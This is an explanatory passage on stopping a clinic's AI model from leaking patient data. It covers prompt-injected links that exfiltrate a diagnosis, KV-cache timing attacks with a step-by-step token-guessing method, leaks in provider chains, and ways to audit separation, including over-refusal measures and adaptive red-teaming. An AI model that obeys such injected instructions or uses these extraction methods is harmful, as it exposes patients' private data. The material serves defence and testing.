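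Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. This makes it harder to leak a word by visiting one address per letter, but doesn't always hide the word. An agent that spelled "epilepsy" this way would still produce "epilsy".

### Stopping the clinic's link

The clinic can do better than any of these checks, because its assistant needs only a few links. The application can keep a fixed list of pages, such as directions to the clinic and the genuine claim form. The model writes only the name of a page, and the application inserts the URL and removes every other link and image from the reply.

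| Control | Does it stop the "claim form" link? |
|---|---|
| Searching the reply for the diagnosis | Only if the model spells it in a form the filter recognises |
| A list of permitted sites | Yes, unless a permitted site passes the request on |
| Checking that the exact address is public | Yes, unless the forger has published a page for that diagnosis |
| Addresses written by the application | Yes |

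With the last control, the forged email can still make the model show the wrong link from the list, but the forger receives nothing. As a backup, the clinic can set its web page to load images only from its own server. A label check would also stop the original link if the application treated its address as a message to the site's owner.

The receptionist can no longer open a new insurer's page directly from a summary. The application could show the site's name as plain text so the receptionist can look it up separately. It shouldn't show the full address, because the receptionist might copy it into a browser and send the diagnosis anyway.

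### Asking a person first

Some assistants need to send new messages or open unfamiliar pages, so their developers have them ask the user to approve those actions. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check that detects when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer. Showing the data matters because a receptionist who sees only "Open claim form?" has no reason to refuse.

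People also approve things without reading them carefully. Willison reports on a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides what to allow instead of asking the user each time, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

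The testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. But approval would be a weak last defence even with a much higher refusal rate. The result is about dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often a receptionist would notice a diagnosis in a web address.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude Code plans from 14 August. It also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation. His example is a malicious software package whose instructions look like ordinary setup steps, so auto mode might not block them.

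Developers reduce the number of approval requests by exempting actions that seem harmless, but an exempted action can still leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user without approval. Those emails could contain external images, so opening one could send data to an attacker. The clinic should ask for approval rarely, but it needs to check what each exempted action causes other software to do.

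### Restricted modes

Some products let users turn off several routes at once. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for business customers in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live requests leave OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, and limits images in replies. These limits are fixed, so a prompt injection can't make the model lift them.

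Willison welcomes this approach but infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker. OpenAI recommends the mode only for people who handle sensitive data, because it removes features that many users want.

OpenAI's help page for Lockdown Mode lists several remaining risks. Injections can still enter through stored pages or uploaded files and make an answer wrong. The mode doesn't affect memory, or the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Users with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat on the web, and a convincing fake error message might persuade them to do so.

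Connected apps are the main gap for organisations, because Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable them in workspaces run by an administrator. OpenAI advises against letting an app write anything that a malicious person might see, even if the app is trustworthy. At the clinic, if the insurer has access to a staff calendar, an injected instruction could make the assistant add a note containing Ana's diagnosis, which the insurer could read without the assistant sending a message.

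## Keeping customers apart on shared servers

The clinic's prompts could be exposed even if its own application leaked nothing, because the model it rents runs on servers shared by many businesses. Each model call contains only one tenant's text, but the server may reuse computation from one tenant's prompt to answer another's, and a bug or an intruder on the server can expose both tenants' prompts. Companies that relay the clinic's requests can also read them or keep copies.

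### Why a fast reply can reveal someone else's prompt

Before a model replies, it computes a key and a value for every token in the prompt. The key helps determine how much attention later tokens give to that token, and the value holds the information they receive from it. The server stores both in a key-value cache so that it doesn't recompute them for each new token of the reply.

A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same thousand tokens, the server can compute the keys and values for those tokens once, store them in a prefix cache, and use them for both prompts. Reuse stops at the first token that differs, even if everything after it is identical.

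Reusing a cached opening shortens the wait for the first token of the reply. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured this with a 7-billion-parameter model on vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds when the server had to process a 2,119-token opening, and 32.8 milliseconds when the opening was already in the cache. By default, vLLM and similar programs identify cached text by its tokens, regardless of who sent it. A tenant who gets an unusually fast reply can therefore infer that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

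### Guessing one piece at a time

With 50,000 possible tokens, a 20-token secret has 50,000²⁰ possible values, or about 10⁹⁴. Nobody could try them all. A shared cache makes guessing feasible because it confirms partial guesses:

1. The attacker starts with text that they know comes before the secret.
2. They add a guess at the next token, send the result as their own request and time the reply.
3. If the reply is fast, they keep the guess. Otherwise they try another.
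4. They repeat this for each token.

Each token takes at most 50,000 tries, so the whole secret takes at most 20 × 50,000, or one million.

An attacker can reduce this further by having a language model suggest likely next tokens. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* that PROMPTPEEK, an attack presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, needed 148 to 306 requests per token. At that rate, 20 tokens would take about 3,000 to 6,100 requests. They give success rates of 99% for recovering a user's input and 95% for recovering a whole prompt. Addagada describes PROMPTPEEK as a search through a list of known prompts, but a request count per token fits token-by-token guessing better.

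Another attack, EarlyBird, worked on both commercial services and open-source software. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) reports that EarlyBird's classifier recognised 99% of cache hits and mistook 0.3% of misses for hits.

Some servers make this kind of guessing much harder. Current versions of vLLM normally match text in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker gets no confirmation until all 16 are right. Addagada puts the number of possible blocks at about 10⁸³ for a model with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens.

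That protection fails when the attacker already knows most of the block. Suppose the clinic's prompt always contains the same instructions, followed by the patient's name and diagnosis. An attacker who has extracted the instructions can add "Ana Ruiz" and "epilepsy" and send the result to the same model. A fast reply suggests that the clinic has recently served Ana and that she has epilepsy. Addagada makes the same point about bank accounts. Finding an unknown eight-digit account number could take 100 million guesses, but checking whether the bank's assistant has just handled a particular account takes only one guess.

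The attacker also has to reproduce everything before the diagnosis exactly, along with the rest of its block. The guess fails if that text includes a detail they can't predict, such as the time the chat began. The timing difference may also be tiny. If the saving in Addagada's test was spread evenly over the opening, one block accounted for about 0.9 milliseconds. The difference would be larger if a long fixed passage followed the diagnosis, because a correct guess would match that passage too.

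The clinic should put private data after the fixed instructions, and it can insert a long random string, different for each patient, just before the data. Other tenants then can't reproduce the text before Ana's record, but the server can still reuse the clinic's instructions for every patient.

Another patient would find it hard to attack Ana this way. The application writes everything before a patient's first message, including that patient's own record, so the attacker's prompt differs from Ana's before the attacker can add a guess.

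### Busy servers weaken the signal

Other people's requests also affect how long a reply takes. Abu Bakar tested how much this matters on a vLLM server that real users were using throughout. The study measures the signal as

*d* = (average uncached time − average cached time) / *s*,

where *s* is the typical variation in the timings. With only the real users, *d* was 0.78. It fell to 0.21 when two automated workers also sent a steady stream of requests. Raising the number of workers to eight made no clear further difference.

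The cached request was faster than the uncached one in 79% of pairs before the extra load and 63% after it, where guessing would give 50%. An attacker can compensate by repeating the measurement. If the measurements are independent, a majority vote over nine pairs is right about 98% of the time without the extra load and 80% with it. But each test puts the guess into the cache, so the attacker has to wait for that entry to expire or push it out with unrelated requests before testing the guess again.

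The signal also collapsed on a model spread across two machines, but two small tests with SGLang, another program for running models, were inconclusive. Abu Bakar doesn't claim that heavy load is a defence, and the clinic shouldn't treat it as one, since an attacker can wait until the servers are less busy.

Heavy use also helps by filling the server's memory, which makes the server discard stored text sooner. PROMPTPEEK recovered shorter stretches of text with more than about 200 simultaneous users. Stored text expires even without heavy use. Chu and colleagues list expiry times of 5 minutes for Anthropic, 5 to 10 minutes for OpenAI, an hour by default for Google, and hours to days for DeepSeek. Providers may have changed these times since 2025.

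### Separate caches, selective sharing and delayed replies

The most direct defence is to stop one customer's requests from matching another's text. This doesn't require separate memory. vLLM identifies each block by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. KVGov, Addagada's design, adds a salt, which is a secret value that differs for each customer:

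*h*₀ = *H*(salt, block 0), *h*ⱼ = *H*(*h*ⱼ₋₁, block *j*).

Each hash depends on the previous one, so adding a salt at the start changes them all. Two tenants with different salts then get different hashes even if they send identical prompts, and neither gets a faster reply because of the other. vLLM offers a salt, but the provider has to turn it on.

The drawback is that the server has to process common openings again for each customer. Addagada suggests adding the salt only where the private text begins. For a prompt with 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, this would keep an estimated 93% of the time that full sharing saves. This approach is safe only if the shared part is public. If the clinic's staff rule were in that part, another customer could test guesses at its wording.

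SafeKV, by Chu and colleagues, selects which blocks to share based on their text. It treats every new block as private at first. Simple rules then check for things like phone numbers, a small model checks for less obvious personal data, and a larger model classifies the uncertain cases. SafeKV shares a block only after it passes these checks, and makes it private again if the pattern of requests looks like probing. A classifier built to find personal data could easily miss the clinic's rule about reserved slots, because the rule contains no personal data.

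*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) hides the difference in response time between cached and uncached text by delaying only some replies. Delaying every reply would also hide it, but would remove most of the benefit of caching. The system counts how many new continuations people try after the same sensitive opening. Once the count passes a limit, it delays replies so that cached text seems to take as long as uncached text. The graphics processor still uses the cache, so it has more time for other requests. In tests with three published attacks, the success rate fell almost to the level of guessing.

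Mirage relies on the attacker needing many guesses. Someone reconstructing an unknown document does need many, but someone who only wants to check whether Ana has epilepsy may need just one or two. Yan and Zhang don't claim to protect against the first few probes.

| Defence | What it stops | Speed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cache per user | All matches between users | First token 2% to 39% later in Chu and colleagues' tests, and about 45% later in one of Yan and Zhang's | Slowest when many users share an opening |
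| SafeKV | Matches on text it classifies as private | Up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches | Private text that it misclassifies |
| KVGov, with the salt after the shared text | Matches beyond the shared text | Keeps an estimated 93% of the saving in the example above | Tested only in simulation |
| Mirage | Long series of guesses | Up to 1.6 times the throughput of defences that separate users | The first few guesses |

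The speed figures come from different models and workloads, so they are only roughly comparable. They also overstate how much separation would slow the clinic's service. The tests gave each user a separate cache, but a provider could give each tenant one. The clinic's patients would then share the cached copy of its instructions, and the clinic would lose only the reuse of text it has in common with other businesses. A cache per tenant seems the best choice for a service that handles medical records.

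A salt doesn't protect caches that store finished replies and reuse them for questions with a similar meaning. The provider has to search each customer's stored replies separately.

A clinic that rents a model usually can't choose among these defences, but it can ask the provider whether a cache entry is available to one user, one customer account or everyone, and whether the same limit applies to models the provider runs through partners. The clinic can't learn either from a published expiry time.

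### When the serving software mixes customers up

Separate caches rely on the serving software to track which data belongs to which customer. In 2023, a caching bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles and histories of other people's chats, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it.

In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a more direct leak. They exploited a known security flaw in an older version of vLLM to make it reuse the first request's stored keys and values for every other request. Two simulated users, Alice and Bob, then introduced themselves at the same time, and both received a reply that greeted Alice.

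Their defence, GIFT, applies the idea of labelled data to graphics processors, with the user who owns the data as the label:

1. The user's device converts the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with that user's key.
2. The serving software schedules the work but handles only encrypted data.
3. A small trusted program called the monitor decrypts the data just before it goes to the graphics processor, and records who owns each stretch of the processor's memory.
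4. As the processor works, the monitor uses rules prepared in advance to determine who owns each result. It rejects operations that would mix two users' data.
5. The monitor encrypts the reply with its owner's key before returning it to the serving software.

The rules are possible because a language model repeats a limited set of operations, and researchers can work out beforehand where each one moves data. Earlier methods that tracked every instruction on a graphics processor could make it three times slower, while GIFT reduced throughput by at most 5%. The monitor has 5,600 lines of code, compared with 146,000 for vLLM, so it should be easier to check for mistakes.

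GIFT doesn't cover timing, so a provider that used it would still need one of the cache defences. Even perfect cache separation might not prevent the bug that sent Alice's name to Bob. The clinic would also have to decide who counts as a user. A single key for the whole clinic would separate its data from other tenants' data, but wouldn't separate Ana's data from another patient's.

### Two million prompts with traceable secrets

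These defences apply to the company running the model, but the clinic's request may pass through several other companies first. An aggregator such as OpenRouter forwards each request to a hosting company, which may resell another company's service.

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, planted fake secrets in such requests to test where the requests go. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports three breaches at providers, theft of prompts, and settings that failed to prevent data retention.

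From July to November 2026, researchers sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. The prompts contained unique web addresses and credentials, including keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts. Each secret went into only one request to one provider, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, so if anyone used it, the researchers could identify the request it came from.

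Attackers broke into at least three hosting providers. In the largest case, they stole a couple of hundred Amazon keys, tried some within hours and made tens of thousands of calls with them, as Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports. The earliest break-in was in mid-July, and none of the three providers knew about the break-ins until Dragos told them, according to KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026). Some of the stolen prompts came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Moore concludes that the attackers were copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems.

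Other people got customers' prompts without breaking in. Several resellers on a marketplace for model access could read and keep them with ordinary logging. Moore identified which routes leaked prompts by sending identical requests to the same model through different resellers and watching which secrets somebody later used.

The experiment also tested zero data retention, a setting under which a provider shouldn't routinely store prompts or replies after processing them. UA.News reports that systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the planted addresses from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October, and from about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero retention. Some of those marked requests had gone to American hosting companies that resold the laboratory's models.

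Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that someone in China first opened 24 days after the request, and Cybernews reports visits months later. A system that opens a link immediately may not have stored the prompt, but with delays this long, somebody must have kept at least the addresses. Moore's explanation is that "a privacy flag only binds the first hop", so the company that accepts the setting may pass the request to one that doesn't honour it.

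These results don't show how common such leaks are across all providers. The method also misses anyone who copied a prompt but never used the bait. A thief has an obvious reason to use a stolen cloud key, but could read about Ana's epilepsy without doing anything the researchers would detect. Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the providers processed them alongside the test prompts.

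OpenRouter responded on 22 November by removing three providers and withdrawing 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list until they pass new checks. An endpoint is a provider's connection for a particular model. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter hadn't named the three providers by 1 December, and it said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

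Moore recommends either running a model on one's own machines, which is expensive, or buying directly from a major provider. Customers who still need an aggregator can choose the hosting companies themselves instead of accepting the default selection, which may favour the cheapest companies. Software can also remove passwords and keys before a request goes out, but it would not remove "Ana Ruiz, epilepsy".

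### What confidential computing would prevent

Confidential computing uses processor features to protect a running program's memory from the machine's owner. Shi and colleagues combined it with GIFT in a version called GIFT-CC, designed for cases where the operating system and the provider's administrators may be hostile. GIFT-CC reduced throughput by up to 7% in most tests, and by up to 10.7% when used with a technique that speeds up replies by drafting several tokens at once.

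| Risk to the clinic's prompts | Would confidential computing prevent it? |
|---|---|
| An administrator at the hosting company reads the server's memory | Yes |
| A gateway or reseller logs the request | Only if the clinic encrypts the prompt first and the protected program alone can decrypt it |
| The protected program stores prompts or mixes up customers | No, unless it also has controls such as GIFT's |
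| Another tenant times replies from a shared cache | No |
| The model reveals Ana's diagnosis in its reply | No |

The second row matters most for the kind of leak Moore found. If the clinic sends a readable request to an aggregator, protection at the final server comes too late, because every company along the way has already had access to the text. In GIFT-CC, encryption starts on the user's device, so a company in between could log only text it can't read. An aggregator would have to change its service to work this way, since it couldn't inspect the prompt to choose a model or convert it to another provider's format. The clinic would also need proof from the hardware that the program holding the key is the one the provider described.

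## Testing whether a separation holds

The clinic can block outside links, label its records and ask the provider about its caches, but it still has to test whether the finished system keeps information separate. One leaked diagnosis shows that it doesn't. A test that finds no leaks is harder to interpret, because the result depends on what the testers tried and what they counted as a leak.

### The audit in order

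Before testing, the testers need to name the protected information, the observer, and everything the observer can see, because "the assistant is secure" is too vague to test. For example, a stranger who emails the clinic must not learn a patient's diagnosis from the clinic's replies, from requests to the stranger's website, or from the timing of either. Each observer needs a separate statement, since Ana is allowed to learn the time of her visit but the stranger is not.

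The rest of the audit has five steps:

1. Build a copy of the application with invented patients but the same model, prompt, tools and settings.
2. Plant a unique marker in each protected place, such as an invented drug name in a patient's record.
3. Try to get the markers out.
4. Run pairs of tests that differ only in the secret, and compare everything the observer can see.
5. Run ordinary tasks, and count successes and needless refusals.

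The testers can tell which separation failed if they put a different marker in the system prompt, the mailbox and each record. They should search the assembled context as well as the replies. If Ana's context contains a marker from another patient's record, access control has failed, even if the marker never appears in a reply.

The attempts in step 3 should vary. A direct attempt asks for the information. An indirect one asks for something else, such as a translation of the instructions, or puts an instruction in an email that the assistant will read. A multi-turn attempt builds up over several messages. Sharma and colleagues found that models can leak more as a conversation goes on.

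Tests for injection should include harmless instructions. A model might refuse to send a diagnosis to a stranger because the request looks harmful, yet still obey the stranger when the request looks innocent. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), attackers tried to trigger tool calls unrelated to the user's task, such as logging someone's blood pressure while the user was booking a tutor.

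### Planted markers in ContextLeak

If a model had no reason to mention a marker, its absence from the replies means little. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, designed an audit around this problem for applications that put private examples in the context to teach a model a task:

1. The auditor chooses a marker, such as a random string of 64 characters, and a request whose answer should depend on whether the marker is present.
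2. In each run, the marker replaces one of the private examples with a probability of 50%.
3. The auditor sends the request through the protected application and guesses from the output whether the marker was there.
4. After many runs, usually 100, the auditor counts the correct guesses.

An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance, so the audit has detected no leak. An accuracy of 100% means full leakage.

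The researchers tested three models with three defences. Two were based on prompts, and in the third, GPT-5 checked the output and replaced anything sensitive with "None". The GPT-5 check always stopped an ordinary prompt injection that asked for private data. The audit still found full leakage with every defence and model. It requested one of two harmless labels, so the output contained nothing that looked sensitive.

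This is a worst case because the auditor knows the exact marker, but someone who suspects that Ana has epilepsy also knows what to ask about and needs only a yes-or-no answer.

The audit can also check a claim of differential privacy. If *δ* is 0, the true *ε* must be at least

max{ln(TPR / FPR), ln((1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR))},

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of runs with the marker that the auditor identifies correctly, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of runs without it that the auditor wrongly flags. With rates of 90% and 10%, the result is ln 9, or about 2.2. A method that claims an *ε* of 1 would then be broken, unless the result was a statistical fluke.

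Choi and colleagues conclude that existing methods either leak completely or make the application much worse at its task. In their results, however, one method for classification remained useful under fairly strong privacy, though it lost accuracy.

### Changing only the secret

Fairoze and colleagues point out that ContextLeak counts data as protected if the model refuses the extraction request, but their own decoders recovered secrets from models that had refused. The clinic therefore needs paired tests on ordinary requests too. The testers send the same messages to two copies of the assistant, one with "epilepsy" in the record and one with "asthma". They compare whatever the chosen observer can see of the text, length and timing of the replies, the tool calls, any web requests and any error messages.

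Dongol shows that a formal disproof of security supplies a test of whether a separation holds. The tester runs the system once with each of two secrets, keeping the attacker's input the same, and an observer sees a difference between the runs. In his example, an injected email makes an agent fetch a web address containing an account number, so runs with different account numbers request different addresses. Testers can repeat both runs with an agent that ignores the injection. If those runs look the same to the observer, the injection caused the leak.

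Random variation makes the comparison harder. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) examines whether irrelevant details of a test, such as a random seed, can change its verdict. According to the paper, if the server always gives the same output for the same input, one pair of runs can prove an influence. Otherwise, testers must compare how often each outcome occurs, and a difference counts only if it is larger than the difference between identical runs.

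Suppose the assistant suggests phoning reception in 60 of 200 replies when the record contains "epilepsy" and in 30 of 200 when it contains "asthma". Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons. But testers who compare 20 features of the replies can expect about one to differ by chance at the usual 5% level, so they should confirm any difference on new runs.

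Holding other inputs fixed also helps show whether a hidden item affects the output. *CascadeLedger* (2026) audits systems that choose among several models. It replays each decision with the same query, budget and random seed, changing one hidden item at a time. If the decision changes, the audit records a violation, even when the system's log shows no access to that item.

Paired tests can detect influence that simpler tests misjudge. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (Lorup, 2026) studies a model in which a proposer reasons privately and makes a public statement, and a verifier then responds. The verifier could read the private reasoning in one version, and a mask blocked direct access to it in the other. Lorup replaced the private reasoning with text from another problem, kept the public statement and the response fixed, and measured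 whether the response became less likely.

| Test | Private reasoning open | Private reasoning masked |
|---|---|---|
| Shared four-word sequences | Not measured | 84% |
| The same, minus text already in the prompt or public statements | 64% | 54% |
| Repeating a planted marker | 0% | 0% |
| Response became less likely after the swap | 54.4% | 13.6% |

Even with the mask, the two roles shared enough wording to suggest a leak, because both were solving the same problem with the same equations. The markers revealed no leak in either version, apparently because the model ignored irrelevant nonsense. The swap clearly distinguished the two versions. Some influence remained through the model's internal representation of the public statement.

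The results come from one researcher working with one 7-billion-parameter model. The method also needs token probabilities, which a clinic that rents its model may not be able to see. Comparing many ordinary replies is a rougher substitute.

Lorup found that the replacement should have the same number of tokens as the original, because a different length shifts the position of everything after it and can change the result by itself. The clinic should run the test with matched lengths to isolate the effect of the content, then again with realistic lengths, because a diagnosis also leaks if its length changes the timing of a reply.

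### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it detects | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The marker, word for word | Misses paraphrases, translations and encoded text |
| Overlap | Partial copies | Misses paraphrases, and flags wording the model would have used anyway |
| Semantic judge (usually another model) | Paraphrases and many hints | Makes mistakes, and misses clues that aren't in the meaning of the text |
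| True-positive minus false-positive rate | Any difference that the chosen guesser can exploit | Misses differences that a better guesser would find |

The last measure corrects for lucky guesses. A guesser who always answers "epilepsy" identifies every patient with epilepsy but wrongly flags everyone else, so the score is 0. If the secret is present in half of the runs, a guesser's accuracy is (1 + score) / 2. The decoder that Fairoze and colleagues trained on memories far outscored a judge that looked only for explicit mentions, so a low score from a judge doesn't rule out a leak.

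*The Attacker Moves Second* warns that model-based raters can be fooled, so the clinic should have people review a sample of the judge's decisions, including replies it passed.

### Refusals and task success

An assistant that answers every message with "Please ring reception" would pass most leakage tests. Testers therefore also need to report how often the assistant completes ordinary tasks, how often it refuses harmless requests, and whether it still finishes the user's task during an attack. Some harmless requests should resemble forbidden ones. For example, Ana might ask what the clinic has on record about her own visit.

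*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes also measuring how often the system asks for approval. This is sensible because a defence can look safe and useful while leaving tired staff to make dozens of decisions a day.

### What no leaks in 300 trials means

Suppose each trial has the same probability *p* of a leak, and *n* independent trials produce none. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run that clean would happen only 5% of the time:

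(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. It recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise assume an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

| Trials without a leak | Upper bound | Leaks in a million similar conversations, at the bound |
|---|---|---|
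| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 15,000 | 0.02% | 200 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

These figures are upper bounds rather than forecasts. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such a bound in later predictions out of caution can backfire. They prefer to start from what people already know about the risk, partly because standard ways of assuming no knowledge can give different predictions. After 300 clean trials, for example, a uniform prior predicts about 3,300 leaks in a million conversations, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, predicts about 1,700. If ordinary code keeps the diagnosis out of the context, the clinic has good reason to expect far fewer leaks.

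The bound also applies only to the kind of attempt tested. Results from 300 polite questions in English are little evidence of how the application handles Spanish or forged emails, and sending ten questions 30 times each mostly measures how it handles those ten. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%.

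*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an automated attacker that learned from earlier replies eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A filter in the application's own code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks had been independent, the rule of three would put the filter's leak rate below 0.02%, but they weren't, and a new strategy might still succeed. The result is still good evidence for filters when the secret has a fixed form.

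### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* found that attackers who adapted to 12 published defences broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of these defences had reported almost no successful attacks.

Several 2026 papers have responded by testing improved defences more severely or by claiming less. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low failure rates on fixed attacks failed in up to 50.0% of cases against adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used 40 cases selected because they were vulnerable, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. *MINE* (2026) tested its defence against an attacker who knew the full design. The attack succeeded in 4.76% of cases on one dataset, where the model answered 85.45% of questions correctly, and in 23.20% on another,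 where it answered 65.13% correctly. This test is more informative than a fixed one, but the defence's inventors designed the attack, and someone else might find a better one.

*RAISED* (2026) claims robustness only to fixed attacks. It also reports tests with an automated attacker, which had no successful attacks to learn from in most configurations. It doesn't count this in the defence's favour, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

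*GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained and used to harden GPT-5.6. The attacker has had less training on multi-turn attacks, so a developer shouldn't assume GPT-5.6 is equally robust in long conversations.

Kurakin and colleagues measured how much a test's result depends on the attacker. They gave 16 cooperating agents up to 320 attempts on each of 100 scenarios. When the weaker Gemini Flash models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario through the first 150 attempts. When Argon was the attacker, it resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 attempts and 66% after all 320. A tester with only the weaker attackers would have found no failures in the first 150 attempts. These tests switched off the defences outside the model, so a complete product may do better.

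Human testers are still worth including. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, people collectively succeeded in every scenario, while automated search succeeded in 69% of them. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks reused from a public competition work less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But those attacks were fixed, so the result shows little about what the same people could do against a new target. For the clinic, a reasonable plan is to run an automated attacker with a stated budget, then give a few people the design of the defences and several days to break them.

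### The clinic's tests

| Boundary | Test | Pass condition | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff rule from patients | Change "two slots" to "three" in any prompt that contains the rule, with the same free times on offer | Replies differ no more than in identical runs | Requests that nobody tried |
| One patient's record from another | Plant markers in the records of several patients called Ruiz | No marker enters another patient's context | Wrong permissions, or someone using Ana's phone |
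| Diagnosis from a forger | Swap the diagnosis, send forged emails, and record all outgoing traffic | The same messages, addresses and timing for both diagnoses | Routes that nobody recorded |
| Emails from the choice of action | Send emails with unrequested instructions, both harmful and harmless | No tool call beyond the user's task | A stronger attacker, or false facts in a permitted step |
| Prompts from other tenants | With the provider's consent, time matching prompts from two test accounts | No speed-up from the other account's prompts | Busy servers, or later changes to the cache |
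| Prompts from intermediaries | Put a unique web address in each test request | Nobody opens the addresses | Someone who copies a prompt without using it |

The clinic should also run ordinary bookings with the same settings before it releases a change. A change that blocks every forged email might also stop the assistant from answering real insurers.

### A test result and a proof

A leak is easy to verify by repeating the request that caused it, but proving that there is no leak requires ruling one out for every permitted request. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, show that ruling out leaks is co-NP-complete in general, even for deterministic models, so a fast method that works for every model is unlikely to exist. They found efficient methods for some very restricted models, but two layers of full attention are enough to make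 the problem hard.

They also measured how much a limited test can miss. For models with planted secrets, they recorded the responses to a fixed set of 4,096 prompts. Thirty combinations of secret and model leaked on at least one prompt. A tester who picked 256 of these prompts at random would, on average, find no leak in 41.06% of those combinations.

Processing prompts in batches instead of one at a time changed the verdict in one of 48 cases. The clinic should therefore test the assistant with the settings it will use in practice.

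A proof about the surrounding software can cover every input because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. The clinic might prove that its code sends email only to addresses in its own records, whatever the model outputs. This wouldn't show that the addresses are correct or that the email contains the right facts. The proofs for LLMbda and for Dongol's example agents hold only under their stated assumptions.

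Tests can check some of those assumptions, for instance by revealing a second route to the mail server that the proof left out. When the provider replaces the model, the clinic has to repeat its tests of the model's behaviour, but the proof about email addresses still holds as long as the code hasn't changed.
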